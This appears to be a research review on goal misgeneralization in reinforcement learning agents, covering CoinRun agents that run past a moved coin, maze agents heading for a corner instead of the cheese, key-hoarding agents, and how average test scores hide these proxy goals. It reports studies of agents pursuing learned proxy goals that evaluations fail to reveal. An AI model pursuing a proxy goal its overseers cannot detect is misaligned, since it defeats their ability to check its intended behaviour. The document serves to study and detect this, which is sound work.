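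Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal an agent learns when the reward is consistent with several. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. In the simplest version, the maze contained no other object, so "go to the cross", "go to the red thing" and "go to any object" all earned the full reward. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

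The choices were orderly enough that a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, crosses attracted the agents most strongly, and black had the weakest effect. When Brown and Young then trained the agents on a second object, preferences from the first stage persisted. So an agent's goal can depend on what it learned earlier, even if its current training levels and score don't show it.

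### How many distinguishing levels does training need?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction in three small grid worlds. They modelled these on games in which Langosco and colleagues had trained agents without any distinguishing levels. In each grid world, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the mouse gets a reward for reaching the cheese. On ordinary levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, and the proxy goal is to go to that corner. On distinguishing levels the cheese can be anywhere.
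- *Cheese on a Dish* has the same reward, but the cheese normally lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. Distinguishing levels place the two separately, and the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either.
- In *Keys and Chests*, the mouse gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so it pays to collect every key. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, and a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time picking up more than it can use.

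The researchers wrote one generator for ordinary levels and one for distinguishing levels, and mixed their output with a distinguishing share of between 0.00001 and 0.1. They also trained agents with shares of 0 and 1 for comparison. The standard method, *domain randomization*, draws new levels at random from the mixture throughout training. After 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, they measured each agent's return on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of nearly 1.

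Agents trained by domain randomization misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. That figure is approximate because 10% was also the largest mixed share tested. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization. In a modified CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough, but they tried no smaller share above zero.

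Two other measurements suggest that these agents had the wrong goal and had not simply lost their skills. They earned high returns on ordinary levels at every mixed share. On distinguishing levels, agents that rarely reached the cheese often reached the corner or the dish. The evidence is less direct for Keys and Chests, where the researchers had no simple proxy reward to measure, so they used the average number of keys the mouse was carrying.

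Even a 1% share can amount to thousands of levels. Under the published settings, each of 256 parallel copies of the game gets a new maze every 128 steps, so a run of 200 million steps covers roughly 1.6 million mazes. At 1%, an agent in Cheese in the Corner would have met about 16,000 mazes from the distinguishing generator, yet agents trained this way still headed for the corner. The proportion evidently matters as well as the number, as one would expect if training responds to the average.

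Longer training also helped in Cheese on a Dish, where agents trained with a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued beyond 200 million steps. This agrees with the theorem if longer training lowers $\varepsilon$. But at smaller shares the improvement tailed off, and even after 1.5 billion steps domain randomization did worse than most of the methods that search for levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible return.

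The thresholds are specific to these games and shouldn't be read as a general safety margin. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent observes several grids of zeros and ones. The researchers marked the dish's position in six of these grids and the cheese's in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When they marked the dish only once, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small shares. Repeating the mark made it much more prone to misgeneralize. The same $\alpha$ can therefore be harmless or harmful depending on how prominent the proxy is.

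An ordinary test would also have revealed little about the shortcut in Cheese in the Corner. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of ordinary levels and 7% of levels from the distinguishing generator. In a test of 1,000 levels, with a nominal 1% from the distinguishing generator, a mouse that fetched every reachable cheese in the corner but never found one anywhere else would fail on about 188 levels. The shortcut would explain only nine of those failures. The mouse's average would be 0.812, compared with 0.821 for one that always fetched the cheese when it could. Someone auditing its errors, as the radiologist did with the chest X-rays, would first have to remove the unsolvable mazes, which a path-finding program can do.

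### Diluted and absent strata

When $\alpha$ is small but greater than zero, the stratum on which the agent fails is present in the test but *diluted*. An evaluator who separated the levels with the cheese in the corner from the others would see the success rate drop. But someone has to think of that division or find it by a search, and the test has to include enough of the rare levels. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a random test of 100 levels has a 37% chance of including none. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) similarly argues that standard tests of reinforcement learning agents are very inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety.

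When $\alpha$ is zero, the stratum is *absent*. The weighted sum reduces to $S = s_{\text{ord}}$, so the agent's success on distinguishing levels does not affect the score. An agent with the proxy goal and one with the intended goal can then earn the same return on every test level. If they do, their returns are also equal in any group of levels, so no breakdown of the results can show the difference between them. A larger test from the same generator cannot show it either.

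Better training doesn't solve the problem when $\alpha = 0$. Theorem 1 then holds even for $\varepsilon = 0$, so a policy with the highest possible training return may still pursue the proxy goal. If $\alpha > 0$, a policy with exactly the highest training return must also do as well as possible on the distinguishing levels that occur in training.

Strictly speaking, only the diluted case is hidden stratification, because the term refers to groups within the test set. The chest X-rays fit this definition, but ordinary CoinRun does not, because the coin never moves and the test set therefore has no group of levels that would reveal the shortcut.

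The two cases call for different tests, which D'Amour and colleagues describe separately. A *stratified evaluation* divides an existing test set by some feature and compares the scores, so it can expose a diluted stratum. A *shifted evaluation* draws its test cases from a deliberately different distribution, so unlike a stratified evaluation, it can test an absent stratum. They also connect underspecification with what causal researchers call a lack of positivity, meaning that some combination of features never occurs in the data. In ordinary CoinRun, the missing combination is a level with the coin somewhere other than the end.

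A stratum can also be absent from training but present in the test, and researchers sometimes arrange this on purpose. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, a task in which a jet of water is a known shortcut. When trained on the full set of images, the classifier was at least 99.6% accurate on held-out ones, which left no fault to study. The researchers therefore removed fireboats without jets and lifeboats with jets from the training images, but kept fireboats without jets in the test.

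The same work includes two image collections in which 2% of the training images go against the spurious correlation, and a third, of tissue samples, in which none do. Each has a test set of 1,000 images, balanced so that the shortcut no longer predicts the class. With two equally common classes, a classifier that used only the shortcut would score 98% on images with the same mix as the 2% training sets and 50% on the balanced test set.

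Such a test is easier to build for a generated game than from a hospital archive, because a programmer can change the generator to produce as many of the missing levels as the test needs. But the programmer must first suspect a particular proxy goal, because the ordinary results give no sign of it. Langosco and colleagues suspected that CoinRun agents might learn to run to the end of the level, and tested this by moving the coin.

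## What happens in CoinRun when the coin is moved?

When the coin is not at the end of the level, an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun tends to ignore it and head for the end. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) first reported this in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the 2022 paper by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. People had publicly discussed such failures since at least 2016, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had demonstrated one in a trained agent.

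The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin at the far right of every level. They were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for games of this kind. The network had no memory, so the agent chose each action from the current image alone. The large number of levels was essential because an agent that sees too little variety tends to memorise sequences of actions, and would then fail on new levels for reasons unrelated to its goal.

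For the test, the researchers placed the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, and sometimes ran into the coin by accident.

### Two ways to miss the coin

The return doesn't show why an agent missed the coin, so the researchers counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal misgeneralization, in which it reached the end of the level without the coin. If two agents each get the coin in 60% of episodes, one may die in the remaining 40% while the other safely reaches the end without the coin.

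Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it, so the researchers also ran a baseline with an invisible coin. Goal misgeneralization was less frequent when the coin was visible. The agents may therefore have responded somewhat to the sight of the coin, even though they mostly behaved as if it weren't there.

The researchers trained further agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of cases. At 2%, the agent left the coin behind about a third as often as an agent trained without any random placement, and larger shares generally reduced the rate further. But the agents also died or got stuck more often, plausibly because fetching a coin from an awkward ledge takes more skill than running right. The success rate therefore rose by less than the rate of misgeneralization fell, and someone who looked only at the average return would have underestimated how much the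 agent's goal had changed.

### Past the end wall

In an ordinary level, an agent whose goal is to reach the end and an agent that only moves right behave the same way, because a wall closes off the level. Langosco and colleagues told the two apart by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. An agent that stopped at 3% of walls would have only about a 3% chance of going through all 114.

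When the wall at the coin's original location was open, the agent didn't stop there, so one common description of the experiment is slightly wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the agent ignored the coin and navigated to the coin's original location. The agent's behavior looks like this when a solid wall stands there.

PPO trains two parts of a network together: an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. PPO uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The researchers collected the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

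So the critic had also learned a proxy, but a different one from the actor's. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, and the agent then continued into an area where the critic's estimate was lower. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch between actor and critic could produce goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the intended goal.

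The 950 images don't prove that the coin had no effect on the network. The researchers also calculated which pixels most affected the critic's estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin did stand out occasionally. In the image comparison, the critic's estimate was highest just when the agent was about to finish without the coin, so an evaluator without access to the reward couldn't spot these failing episodes by looking for a drop in the estimate.

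A related check, using the agent's own uncertainty to tell when it needs help, also failed. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun and a second, the "expert", on levels with the coin moved. The first agent then played moved-coin levels from 1,000 level seeds and let the expert choose the action whenever its own choice looked uncertain. This raised its success rate, but the agent rarely asked for help when it met a coin in the middle of the level. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked considerably better.

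To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained a controller directly on moved-coin levels to decide when to call the expert. When the controller received the raw image, it called the expert on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never when the coin was absent. When it received only the first agent's internal representation of the image, it called on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. They suspect that the agent's representation doesn't contain the coin at all. This explanation fits the 950 images better than it fits the invisible-coin baseline, which gave weak evidence that the agent responds to the coin. An earlier layer of the network might also detect the coin without passing the information on.

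### What a success rate of 59% hides

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way, on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. From this figure alone, it appears to have partly learned to collect coins.

The researchers then tested a baseline policy that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It took the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. That difference is too large to be sampling error, which is about 0.2 points on each figure with 50,000 levels. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the whole difference comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

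The baseline gives a way to take the average apart. Let $b$ be the baseline's success rate and $s$ the agent's. If the agent takes every coin that the baseline takes, then among the coins that the baseline misses it takes a share of

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

For the standard agent, this share is $(0.5913-0.5550)/(1-0.5550) = 0.0363/0.4450$, or about 8%. Armstrong and colleagues also tested two versions of an agent modified by their method, ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"). The better version took 71.70% of the coins, a share of about 36%.

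| Policy | Coins taken | Share of the coins the baseline misses |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, always moves right | 55.50% | 0% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | at least 8% |
| "Prudent" ACE agent | 65.42% | at least 22% |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | at least 36% |

The ACE agent's success rate in the middle column is about a fifth higher than the standard agent's, but it may be more than four times as high on coins that an agent can't reach just by running right.

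These shares are minimums because they assume that a trained agent takes every coin the baseline takes, which is probably not exactly true. The baseline moves at random and will sometimes hit a coin that a trained agent jumps over. For each such coin, the agent must have taken another that the baseline missed, or its total would be lower. Suppose that the baseline took coins on 5% of all levels where the standard agent did not. The standard agent's share of the remaining coins would then be $(0.0363+0.05)/0.4450$, or about 19%. The two averages alone would allow a share of 100%, since the agent took more coins in total than the baseline missed. Finding the actual share would require running both policies on the same level seeds and counting the levels where both take the coin, which Armstrong and colleagues do not report.

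They do report behaviour in individual levels, which makes a high share unlikely. In one level, the standard agent jumps against the right wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, whereas the ACE agent goes back for the coin. In another, monsters stand beyond the coin. The standard agent stays on the left, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin, which ends the episode before the monsters can reach the agent. Under the two outcome categories, the standard agent's failure in this level would count as getting stuck, a capability failure. But a different goal would have made the level easier, so the categories don't perfectly separate skill from goal.

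A share of 100% may also be impossible for any agent. The smaller network that Cobbe and colleagues trained on unlimited levels solved only about 90% of ordinary test levels. If 90% were also the maximum with the coin moved, the standard agent would have taken at least 11% of the attainable remainder and the ACE agent at least 47%.

The baseline also helps to interpret the result with 2% random placement. If moving right collects more than half of all randomly placed coins, the shortcut misses the coin on fewer than half of the levels with random placement. Assuming that the two groups of researchers placed the coins similarly, the shortcut therefore failed on less than 1% of all training levels, which was enough to change the agent's behaviour substantially.

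### How far to trust the ACE result

The ACE agent solved a different problem from the standard one. It first explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one sample image for each and picked the correct function. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, rewarded by its own estimate of that function. The "prudent" version used no human choice and pursued the average of both candidates.

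The standard agent had neither the exploration nor the extra training. To show how much of the gain came from practice, a fairer control would have trained for another 100,000 steps on the same levels with a reward for going right. Still, those 100,000 steps were only 0.05% of the original training, and they were enough to produce an agent that turns back for the coin. This suggests that the standard agent already had most of the skills it needed but used them to pursue a different goal.

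The researchers have a commercial interest in the method. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, two of the paper's authors, founded Aligned AI, the company that owns ACE. *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* (Kahn, 2023) reported that investors had just put $730,000 into the company at a valuation of $24 million and that a patent was pending. The algorithm is proprietary and the paper does not explain how it works, so other researchers cannot use it to reproduce the 71.70%. Anyone can reproduce the figures for the standard agent and the baseline by training a standard agent and writing a policy that moves right.

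The baseline agent chose at random only among ways of moving right, though Kahn described it as just performing random actions. This restriction is why it did so well. If it had moved in all directions, its score would have been little evidence of how many coins lie on the way to the end.

Armstrong and colleagues note that their score for the standard agent is quite different from the one Langosco and colleagues published. One of the earlier paper's authors confirmed to them that the two papers used different baselines and called the newer scoring method reasonable. The two papers' percentages therefore can't be compared directly, although both groups saw the same behaviour.

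### A replication with a small shift

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reproduced the failure with a different training method, V-MPO, and a network with memory. The results were averaged over ten training seeds, with each agent tested on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin at the end again ran to the end when it was elsewhere, so the failure does not depend on PPO or on choosing each action from a single image.

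They also repeated the test with an invisible coin, and the agents trained on ordinary levels earned almost the same reward as with a visible one. This is stronger evidence that such agents collect moved coins by accident than the baseline of Langosco and colleagues. The two groups trained their agents differently, which might explain why Langosco and colleagues found a small effect of the coin's visibility and the other group found hardly any.

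Shah and colleagues then widened the range of coin positions in training. Spreading coins uniformly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to produce agents that also collected coins anywhere else in the level. These agents had never seen a coin in the left or middle of the level during training, so they must have learned something more general than a list of places to visit.

Two ways of varying the training levels worked. Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin in few levels, but it could land anywhere, while Shah and colleagues moved it only a short distance but in a large share of the levels.

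### Is a moved coin a hidden stratum?

Strictly speaking, moving the coin changes the distribution of levels and does not uncover a hidden stratum, so the comparison with radiology is imperfect. The X-ray test set already contained cases without drains, and labelling them was enough to reveal the gap, whereas ordinary CoinRun has no levels with the coin away from its usual place.

One reply is that somebody chose both pools of test cases. The X-ray collection included untreated patients because of where its images came from. If every patient in it had already had a drain, there would have been no drain-free stratum, and the same network would have looked equally good. CoinRun lacks moved coins because its designers wrote the generator that way. Once an evaluator adds moved-coin levels to the pool, they form a stratum that the average can conceal. Choosing the pool is part of evaluating a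 system, so leaving out the only levels that could reveal a shortcut is a fault in the evaluation.

A weakness of this reply is that nothing outside the game determines whether coins should move, whereas hospitals receive untreated patients whether or not an evaluator expects them. An evaluator who is free to add any variant can make any agent fail, for instance by inverting the controls.

A variant therefore belongs in the pool if it meets two reasonable conditions: the intended goal makes clear what the agent should do in it, and the agent might meet something like it in use. The moved coin meets the first, since the agent is rewarded for reaching the coin wherever it lies. The second can't really be judged for a toy game. Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin when training never separated it from the end of the level. But they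 argue that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard, and that complex, realistic environments are also likely to contain proxies like the end of the level.

Shah and colleagues add that many features stay fixed during any training, and that developers can't anticipate all the ones that will later change. They propose estimating what fraction of these features cause goal misgeneralization when varied. Without such an estimate, an evaluator can't tell whether the coin's position was an unlucky choice of feature or a typical one. They also count image classifiers that rely on spurious cues as cases of goal misgeneralization, including a pneumonia detector that partly relied on which hospital an X-ray came from. This is a precedent for comparing X-rays with game levels, though Shah and colleagues apply an idea about agents to images rather than the reverse.

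The moved-coin test is a clear case of hidden stratification. The 50,000 levels that Armstrong and colleagues used include some where the coin lies in the path of an agent running right and others where it doesn't. The standard agent presumably did far worse on the second group, but nobody labelled the groups, and the figure of 59.13% doesn't show the difference. An evaluator could easily label them by running the always-right policy several times on each level seed and sorting the levels by how often it took the coin. An agent that pursues the coin should still do fairly well on levels where this policy nearly always fails, while an agent that merely runs right should do badly there. Levels full of monsters would also end up in the low-scoring group, so the evaluator would still need to count deaths separately.

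### From demonstration to prediction

The first experiments were designed to produce goal misgeneralization, so they show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. Later studies found it in other settings, including the game Pong, as *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes. Shah and colleagues included a case that nobody had designed to produce it. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot, and it kept following a bot that visited them in the wrong order, even though it could observe the penalties it received.

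To prevent such shortcuts, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising a policy's largest *regret* instead of maximising its average return. Regret on a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's return. During training, an adversary chooses levels to make the regret as large as possible. If a policy runs past the coin, the adversary will choose levels with the coin elsewhere, however rare they are in ordinary training. A policy that can observe which level it is in could, in principle, act optimally on all of them, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on every mixture of levels.

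This guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose, and it requires a reliable reward on them. An adversary restricted to the level seeds of ordinary CoinRun could never move the coin, so minimising regret would not help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions may be necessary if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, and they mention asking an expert for help as one approach. However, Trinh and colleagues found that the agent tends to ask for help too late in CoinRun.

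Brown and Young now predict which goal an agent will learn. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, represents an agent's preferences as a few numbers and simulates how these would change if training adjusted them to earn more reward. It then predicts, from the training history alone, how often the agent will choose each of two objects in mazes unlike those it trained on. They fitted and tested the method with data from 298 agents and report strong predictive accuracy, including for kinds of training history they had not used to fit it.

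The experiments also showed that reversing the order of two successive goals could significantly change the agent's final preferences. When the goals shared a feature, such as their colour, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the second goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. If a method made similar predictions for CoinRun, an evaluator could use them to decide to try moving the coin before anyone had seen an agent run past it.

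## Which features of a level decide whether the agent takes the shortcut?

The CoinRun agents mostly ran past the coin wherever it lay. By contrast, one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained fetches the cheese in some mazes and ignores it in others. Measurable features of the maze predict much of this difference.

In this game, a mouse starts at the bottom left of a maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The researchers trained 15 agents, each with the cheese placed within a different-sized region in the top-right corner, from a single square to 15 squares by 15. The agent whose cheese was always in the corner square went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy for the cheese unless the region was quite large. The researchers found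 this somewhat surprising, because a mouse that went to the corner square and stopped would usually miss the cheese in a larger region.

### Mazes where the mouse has to choose

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the agent trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 region. The mazes contain no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The routes from the start to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually overlap at first, and the researchers call the square where they split the *decision square*. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. In those mazes, an agent heading for the corner collects the cheese anyway, so its success is weak evidence of which goal it is pursuing.

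The researchers drew 10,000 level seeds at random and ran the agent once in each maze. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those where the cheese lay in the top-right 5×5 region, as it had in training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. If it had also reached the cheese in every discarded maze, its success rate over all 10,000 would have been about 85%, and its failure rate would have dropped from 28.6% to about 15%.

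In some mazes the mouse reached neither the cheese nor the corner, so the 28.6% of failures may include some capability failures.

### What the distances predict

Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, who co-wrote the paper, give a fuller account of the statistics on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. After watching recordings, they suspected that the mouse was more likely to fetch cheese that was close to it or to the corner. They tested 11 features, ten of which were distances between landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the corner, measured both in a straight line and in steps through the maze. The last was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the game grid.

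They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the features and $b_0,\dots,b_k$ are numbers fitted to the data. A negative $b$ for a distance means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as that distance grows. The researchers fitted the formula on 80% of the mazes and measured how often it correctly predicted the outcome in the other 20%. They repeated this with many random splits.

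| Features used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4% |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 76.1% |
| Straight line from cheese to corner square | 77.3% |
| Straight line from cheese to the 5×5 region | 77.5% |
| Three distances together | 82.4% |
| All six features that beat guessing on their own | 84.1% |

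The three distances are the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square, the number of steps from the cheese to the decision square, and the straight-line distance between those last two. Together they cut the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. No formula could have predicted every outcome, because the agent chooses its actions partly at random and ran only once in each maze.

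All three distances have negative coefficients, so the mouse is more likely to fetch cheese that is near the corner or the decision square. This may come from training, when cheese was always near the corner and usually near the mouse by the time the two routes split. Grietzer and Turner suspect that the agent pursues cheese more strongly the more a maze resembles those conditions. The distance from the decision square to the corner was not a useful predictor on its own.

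### Which distance matters?

A feature can predict the outcome without influencing it because it is correlated with one that does. Cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line, and the correlation between these two distances was 0.886. This makes it hard to divide the effect between them with logistic regression, and small changes in the data can shift the estimated effect from one distance to the other.

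Researchers measure this problem with the *variance inflation factor*. For feature $j$ it is

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that the other features predict. Values above 4 are a common warning sign. Among the six predictive features, the factor was about 108 for the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner square, so the other five predicted about 99% of its variance. One of them was the distance from the 5×5 region around that square, which is nearly the same measurement.

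Such overlap can reverse a coefficient's sign. The number of steps from the cheese to the corner had a negative coefficient on its own but a positive one when all six features were in the formula, as if the mouse preferred cheese farther from the corner. Grietzer and Turner treated this kind of reversal as a reason not to interpret a feature. Across 2,000 random splits of the data, only the three distances kept their signs. Grietzer and Turner also tried 200 random subsets of the features. Mini and colleagues report that none of the three distances changed sign in this test, but the forum post mentions a few reversals for the distance between cheese and corner.

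Next, they removed one distance at a time from the formula. Removing the distance between the cheese and the corner lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%. Removing the number of steps to the cheese lowered it only to 81.9%, and removing the straight-line distance to the cheese only to 81.7%. Removing both of these lowered it to about 77.3%, so each can largely replace the other. The 0.7-point drop from removing the straight-line distance is only about 37 of the 5,239 mazes.

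That effect did not replicate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese from the formula did not reduce accuracy, although the other main results held. Results from the other agents also cast doubt on the effect. Mini and colleagues fitted the same formula to 13 agents, trained with regions from 3×3 to 15×15, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for the number of steps and for the distance between cheese and corner were negative for all 13. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative for nine, zero for three and positive for one.

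Editing mazes by hand gave more direct evidence. Grietzer and Turner lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and this reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move, not how often the mouse reached the cheese, because a longer path gives a mouse heading for the cheese more chances to take a wrong turn. Edits that changed the distance between cheese and corner also had the expected effect. Changing only the straight-line distance to the cheese was harder, and the results were mixed.

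Grietzer and Turner call their procedure non-rigorous. They are very confident that the number of steps and the distance between cheese and corner affect the agent's choice, but they have only weak evidence that the straight-line distance to the cheese does.

If the agent valued the cheese and the corner at fixed amounts and discounted later rewards, only the number of steps to each would matter, not the straight-line distance, because the mouse cannot walk through walls. An effect of straight-line distance suggests that the agent responds to where things appear in the image. Grietzer and Turner think that several competing rules of thumb, each stronger in some mazes than in others, describe the agent better than a single goal does. They concede that a cleverly chosen reward function might still fit, such as one that rewards the mouse on every turn for being near the corner and gives it a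 fixed bonus for touching the cheese.

### Changing only the cheese's position

The hand-edited mazes are an example of *matched levels*, which are identical except for one deliberate change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used them more systematically in Cheese in the Corner. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and made 122 levels, one for each other open square where the cheese could be. For each training method and each share of distinguishing levels, they ran one trained agent for 512 steps on every level, then coloured each square on a map of the maze by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

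Let $w$ be the walls, $m$ the mouse's starting square, and $c$ and $c'$ two positions of the cheese. The effect of moving the cheese on policy $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi;w,m,c)-V(\pi;w,m,c')$$

In a random sample of mazes, cheese far from the corner might tend to be in larger mazes with more turns, so any of these features could cause a difference in success. Here both mazes in the comparison have the same walls and start, so only the cheese's position can explain a difference in expected return.

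The maps showed that agents generally did well with the cheese in more positions when they had trained on a larger share of distinguishing levels or with a more advanced method for finding high-regret levels. Some agents also had what the researchers call blind spots, positions where the agent did badly even though its training method worked well elsewhere. An average over the 122 levels would hide them. But the test used only one arrangement of walls and the first of eight training seeds for each setting, so it can't show whether a blind spot comes from the training method or is specific to one agent.

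Matching has limits even when the evaluator controls everything. Moving the cheese changes its distance from the corner and both of its distances from the decision square, so the evaluator cannot tell from the maps which of these matters. To separate them, the evaluator has to edit the walls, as Grietzer and Turner did. The cheese may also be unreachable in some positions, so an evaluator should compare each return with the best possible return on that level.

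Mini and colleagues found 11 channels about halfway through the agent's network that were most active near the cheese's position. In a related comparison, they replaced the grid of numbers in each of these channels with one recorded in another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. This supports the view that the cheese's position influences the choice, although the 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information.

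Radiologists can rarely make matched pairs, such as two X-rays of the same patient with the same collapsed lung, one with a chest drain and one without. Doctors insert the drain to re-expand the lung, so a later X-ray is likely to differ in the lung as well as the drain. It would also be unethical to insert a drain just to test a network. Software can remove a drain from an image, but someone then has to show that the edit changed nothing else the network might use.

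A programmer can easily make matched game levels if the generator accepts the walls and the cheese's position as separate settings, as it does in Cheese in the Corner. Changing the level seed instead usually changes the walls too, so the levels no longer match.

### Does the agent follow colour or shape?

A shortcut can also depend on what an object looks like. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, not counting occasions when it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It apparently followed colour instead of shape. If the designer wanted lines, this is goal misgeneralization, but following either colour or shape would have earned the same reward in training.

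*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the game shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. In many trials of this test, the agent may have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

The same researchers built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible and trained 100 agents that differed only in their training seed. A mouse heading for one object stepped on an invisible second one about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80% of trials as a full preference. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

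The cause is probably how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels. An agent that finds the yellow line using the green channel will have trouble seeing a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. A green line looks the same to it as the line from training. An agent that relies on the red channel should do the reverse. Training favours neither channel, so the choice can differ between training seeds.

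To test this, the researchers trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. Across these agents, the preference between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variance in the preference between the yellow gem and the red line, which was less than the researchers had expected. They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black. They expected no misgeneralization because a red line on black is visible in only one colour channel. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, which the researchers could not explain. Colour channels therefore account for only part of the behaviour.

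### Too many keys

In the keys-and-chests task, where only opened chests earn a reward, the relevant feature is the ratio of chests to keys. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in a corner of the display that show how many keys it is carrying.

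The ratio alone doesn't determine how costly this habit is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a surplus key costs nothing if it lies on the way to a chest, and that even an ideal agent may take a short detour for a key it will soon need. To find the best possible return, they had to compare whole routes. With three keys and ten chests, or ten keys and three chests, the number of possible orders of collection is

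$$3!\times\left[\binom{10}{3}3!\right]\times 5 = 6\times720\times5 = 21{,}600$$

The factor of 5 is the number of ways to alternate between keys and chests so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. In their experiments, the researchers classified levels only by the numbers of keys and chests, so some levels they counted as distinguishing will have penalised the proxy goal very little.

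### Preferences among 24 objects

Brown and Young tested appearance on a larger scale, by letting each agent choose between two objects. They made their 276 pairs from 24 objects, combining four colours with six shapes. One of the colours and two of the shapes had never appeared on a goal in training. They then gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, so that the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ was

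$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

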